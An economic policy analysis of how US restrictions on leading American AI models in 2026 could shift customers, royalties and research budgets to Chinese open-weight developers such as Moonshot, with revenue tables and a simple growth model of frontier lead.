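A customer who loses access to the best closed model can switch to a rival's closed model, go back to an older one, try an open-weight model or wait. Waiting was reasonable in June 2026. The US government put export controls on Fable and Mythos after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards, and told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) described these measures as temporary, and Fable was widely available again by mid-July. According to Fortune, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters, down from 144 percent the quarter before, so the ban may have cost some sales, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

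Many customers have also already switched to cheaper models for the work those models do well. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, uses Kimi K2.6 for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". The work that stays with Fable is more likely to be work where Fable's advantage matters. Mowshowitz wrote that for a large share of his use, he would pay ten times as much for Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol as for the next-best models. If he lost both, he would probably choose another closed model over K3.

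Other customers cannot easily choose a Chinese model. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that several federal departments, NASA and Congress had blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, and that regulated companies had avoided it as a result. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that the law restricts only DeepSeek's models and allows waivers.

### Who would get paid

Customers can use an open-weight model without paying its developer. By late August more than ten companies were selling access to Moonshot's K3, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese report on Moonshot's business abroad. Several, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, run the model on their own GPUs. Under a permissive licence such as MIT, these hosts would not have to pay Moonshot.

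Moonshot therefore wrote its own licence for K3. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, counting its affiliates, must sign a commercial agreement. Some smaller cloud companies have agreed to share revenue. Moonshot was also asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3, but *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (China Economic Review, 2026) described those talks as early and uncertain. Under those terms, an American cloud company would keep at least 70 cents of every dollar its customers spent on K3.

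A developer also gets less data when another company hosts its model. Customers' requests are good training material, which is why Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the ones they relayed to Claude. Moonshot and the large cloud companies had not yet agreed on what usage data Moonshot would receive.

### The followers' finances

The best-known independent Chinese developers are still small businesses compared with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, as Fortune reported, and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to The Next Web. Most of the followers' figures below appear in 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an article about Moonshot's plan to list its shares in Hong Kong:

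| Developer | Revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Funding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Not published | Over $300 million (June) | $2 billion in May, $3.5 billion in July |
| Z.ai | $142 million (January–June) | $1.6 billion (August) | Hong Kong listing in January |
| MiniMax | $117 million (January–June) | Over $800 million (August) | Hong Kong listing in January |
| DeepSeek | $71 million (January–July) | $1 billion (September) | Over $7 billion in June |

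The four annualised figures add up to about $3.7 billion, about what Anthropic and OpenAI together earn in two weeks. Moonshot's figure is from before the launch of K3, and the company's president said that its annualised business revenue multiplied afterwards.

Annualised revenue can also overstate how much a fast-growing company has earned. It usually means recent revenue scaled up to a full year, though LatePost notes that Z.ai and MiniMax have not defined their figures clearly. DeepSeek's $1 billion a year is $83 million a month, more than the company earned in the first seven months of 2026. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes the jump partly to a price increase.

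These companies' revenue does not yet cover most of their research. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of the year, more than twice its revenue, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Serving customers is also expensive, because a language model uses chips and electricity for every token it writes, whereas another user of ordinary software costs almost nothing. 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026) gives gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 26.4 percent for Z.ai and 17.9 percent for MiniMax.

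### What a 5 percent shift would bring

Suppose that 5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue of $27 billion a quarter, or $1.35 billion, came from customers who all switched to one follower. The follower would receive much less than that because its prices are lower. If the customers had been paying Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens and bought the same number of tokens at the prices Gordon listed in July, their spending would fall to:

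| New model | Price per million output tokens | Spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $405 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $119 million |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $23 million |

Customers switching from cheaper closed models would move a larger share of their spending to K3, because K3 costs only modestly less than Claude Opus.

If Moonshot served all the new K3 customers itself, with a gross margin between MiniMax's and Z.ai's, it would have $72 million to $107 million a quarter left for research. If American cloud companies did all the hosting and paid the full 30 percent, it would receive about $122 million and have almost no serving costs. At these margins, Moonshot would make more money from that arrangement than from serving K3 itself, but it would gain no revenue if the hosts paid nothing.

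Z.ai's research spending comes to about $159 million a quarter, so the shift could increase the budget of a follower that size by 46 to 77 percent. On the earlier assumption that a tenfold increase in computing power is worth one year of frontier progress, or 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, increasing a budget by a fraction $x$ is worth

$$14 \times \log_{10}(1+x)\ \text{points}$$

The effect on the follower is between 2.3 and 3.5 points. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose about 0.3 points if their research budgets shrank by 5 percent. The same money has about ten times the effect on the follower because the follower is much smaller.

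The estimate for the follower is generous because it assumes that one developer gets all the customers and that money buys computing power as easily as before. The follower also would not gain another 3 points the next year unless the shift kept growing.

### When money cannot buy chips

Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions days after launching K3, explaining that demand over 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity and that "Our GPUs are feeling it". Shen (2026) also reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Some people who wanted to pay Moonshot that week therefore could not. Publishing the weights on July 27 let other companies serve these customers, but much of the money then went to those companies.

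New customers can even slow a follower down. If a developer cannot get more chips, those it uses to serve customers are unavailable for experiments. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Moonshot promised to devote all its available computing power to existing subscribers. The promise presumably did not cover its research chips, but a longer shortage would have forced Moonshot to choose between customers and research.

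Running K3 well takes a rack of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 chips, which costs $4 million to $6 million, according to an analyst cited in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026). The $122 million in quarterly royalties would buy 20 to 30 such racks, but American export controls keep these chips from Chinese buyers. The usual way around the controls is to rent the chips abroad, which the new limits make harder.

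Followers can free some of their Nvidia chips for training by using Chinese hardware and by running models more efficiently. LatePost reported in August that Z.ai had put more than 50,000 domestic chips into service, and Z.ai says it has cut its cost per token by 80 percent since January. Neither approach depends on American restrictions, but revenue that shifted to followers because of the restrictions would help pay for both.

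This step is much easier for an American open-weight developer such as Amazon or Nvidia. It can buy the chips, and government departments and banks that avoid Chinese models can use its model. If a restriction covered only the most capable closed models, these companies might gain more from each new customer than Moonshot would, though their models would first have to become good enough to attract those customers.

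### Investors, researchers and spare chips

Investors could give a follower much more than its new customers would. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reported that Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion after K3's launch, although it had sought only $1 billion to $2 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The royalties calculated above would take more than seven years to reach that amount. An extra $2 billion spent within a year would roughly quadruple the budget of a follower like Z.ai, which by the same formula is worth almost 9 points. But the follower would need four times the computing power, which export controls make very difficult to obtain.

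Moonshot's investors were responding to a strong model, not to a restriction on its competitors. A long American restriction might still encourage them by reducing the competition, but it would be less likely to draw Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors to Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan in its June round, and Chinese companies such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL supplied much of the rest. 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026) also reports that nearly all the outside investors got no votes. An American fund that lost faith in Anthropic could buy shares in Google or Nvidia more easily than in a Chinese developer. Hong Kong listings make it easier for foreign investors to back Chinese developers, though, and Moonshot was preparing one.

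Some researchers might leave a laboratory that stopped frontier work, and a few could save a follower months by telling it which methods had failed. Most would have closer alternatives than a Chinese developer, such as joining another American company, starting their own or moving to safety research. Their employer might keep them, as Anthropic did when it reassigned more than 100 technical staff during its own delay. Junior researchers at DeepSeek also earn much less than those at Anthropic or OpenAI. Chinese researchers who had been thinking of going home are the most likely exceptions.

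Depending on the rule, restricted laboratories might also order fewer chips or rent out some they already had. A laboratory that had to use its computing power to serve customers instead of training models, as in one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, would have none to spare. If chips did become available, American companies and cloud providers could buy them first. Chinese developers could benefit indirectly, because lower chip prices would make it cheaper for those providers to host Chinese models.

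### Whether open weights slow the frontier

Better-funded followers might also affect the frontier. Ball argues that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on data centres and chips. A developer recovers the cost of a frontier model mainly while nobody else offers anything as good. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until an open-weight model matches it, and nothing afterwards. A nine-month lead would give the developer a $3 billion profit, but a five-month lead would leave it with a $1 billion loss, and investors who expect the shorter lead will not pay for the model. By this reasoning, open-weight models slow progress at the frontier while making its abilities more widely available.

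Mowshowitz accepts Ball's point that open weights reduce the reward for innovation, but says they also "let everyone build on everything", which can speed up progress at the frontier. He thinks this benefit mattered historically, but that the reduced reward would probably outweigh it if governments forced frontier developers to publish their weights. Recent examples offer limited support for the benefit he describes. Cursor and Thinking Machines built on Kimi K2.5, but neither was at the frontier, so they mainly show that open weights help other followers.

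So far investment has kept growing despite the competition. Nvidia and other chip stocks fell after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, yet the largest technology companies went on to increase their AI spending. Ji and Pedone cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that this spending could exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Investment might have grown faster without open-weight models, but frontier developers evidently still expect customers to pay for the best model after cheaper models have matched its predecessor. A restriction would weaken that expectation more than competition has, because developers that cannot sell their newest model can sell only older ones, which followers match first.

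### How displacement and starvation combine

A restriction can help and hurt the same follower, because displacement and starvation act on different parts of its progress. In the growth model, displacement adds some amount $\Delta$ to $g$, the follower's own progress, and starvation reduces $k$, its gain from each point of the frontier's lead $G$, to a lower value $k'$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (g+\Delta) + k'G$$

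At first, the follower speeds up if $\Delta$ is greater than $(k-k')G$, the progress it has lost by learning less from the frontier. If a restriction halves $k$ when the lead is 5 points, this loss is 2.5 points a year for the independent follower and 5 for the dependent one. A gain of 3 points from displaced customers, within the range calculated above, is enough for the first but not for the second. If the frontier still advances 14 points a year, its lead after one year would be:

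| Situation | Lead over independent follower | Lead over dependent follower |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 | 5 |
| Displacement only | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| $k$ halved, no displacement | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| $k$ halved, with displacement | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Teacher cut off, with displacement | 7 | 12 |

The same restriction would bring the independent follower slightly closer to the frontier and leave the dependent one further behind. The two sides of the policy argument may therefore disagree more about how much Chinese developers depend on American models than about economics. Without more chips, $\Delta$ could be close to zero or negative, because serving new customers would take computing power away from research.

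Cutting off only distillers would deprive followers of frontier outputs to train on while sending them few new customers. Honest customers would keep their access, so few would have a reason to leave, apart from those who object to identity checks or whose requests the filters block by mistake. If the cut-off works, it is the best of the restrictions for preserving the frontier's lead.

Limiting a new model to vetted users keeps followers from training on its outputs, but it also shifts some demand to their models. This shift is small while closed models that are nearly as good remain on sale, as they did when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and it grows once an open-weight model is better than any closed model ordinary customers can buy.

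The same delay applies if developers stop training better models or keep them unreleased. Customers lose nothing at first, and they would not have a strong reason to switch until followers matched the models still on sale, which takes about 5 to 7.5 months in the growth model. A developer with an unreleased better model could then win many of them back by releasing it, but one that had stopped training would have nothing new to sell.

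Withdrawing a model that people already use, as the US did in June, does the most to help followers displace the leaders, because it turns customers away at once and followers keep all the outputs they have already collected. If only one company has to withdraw its model, most of its customers can switch to another closed provider, and so can the distillers. Followers gain the most customers when a withdrawal covers every leading American company and lasts long enough that waiting becomes expensive for customers.
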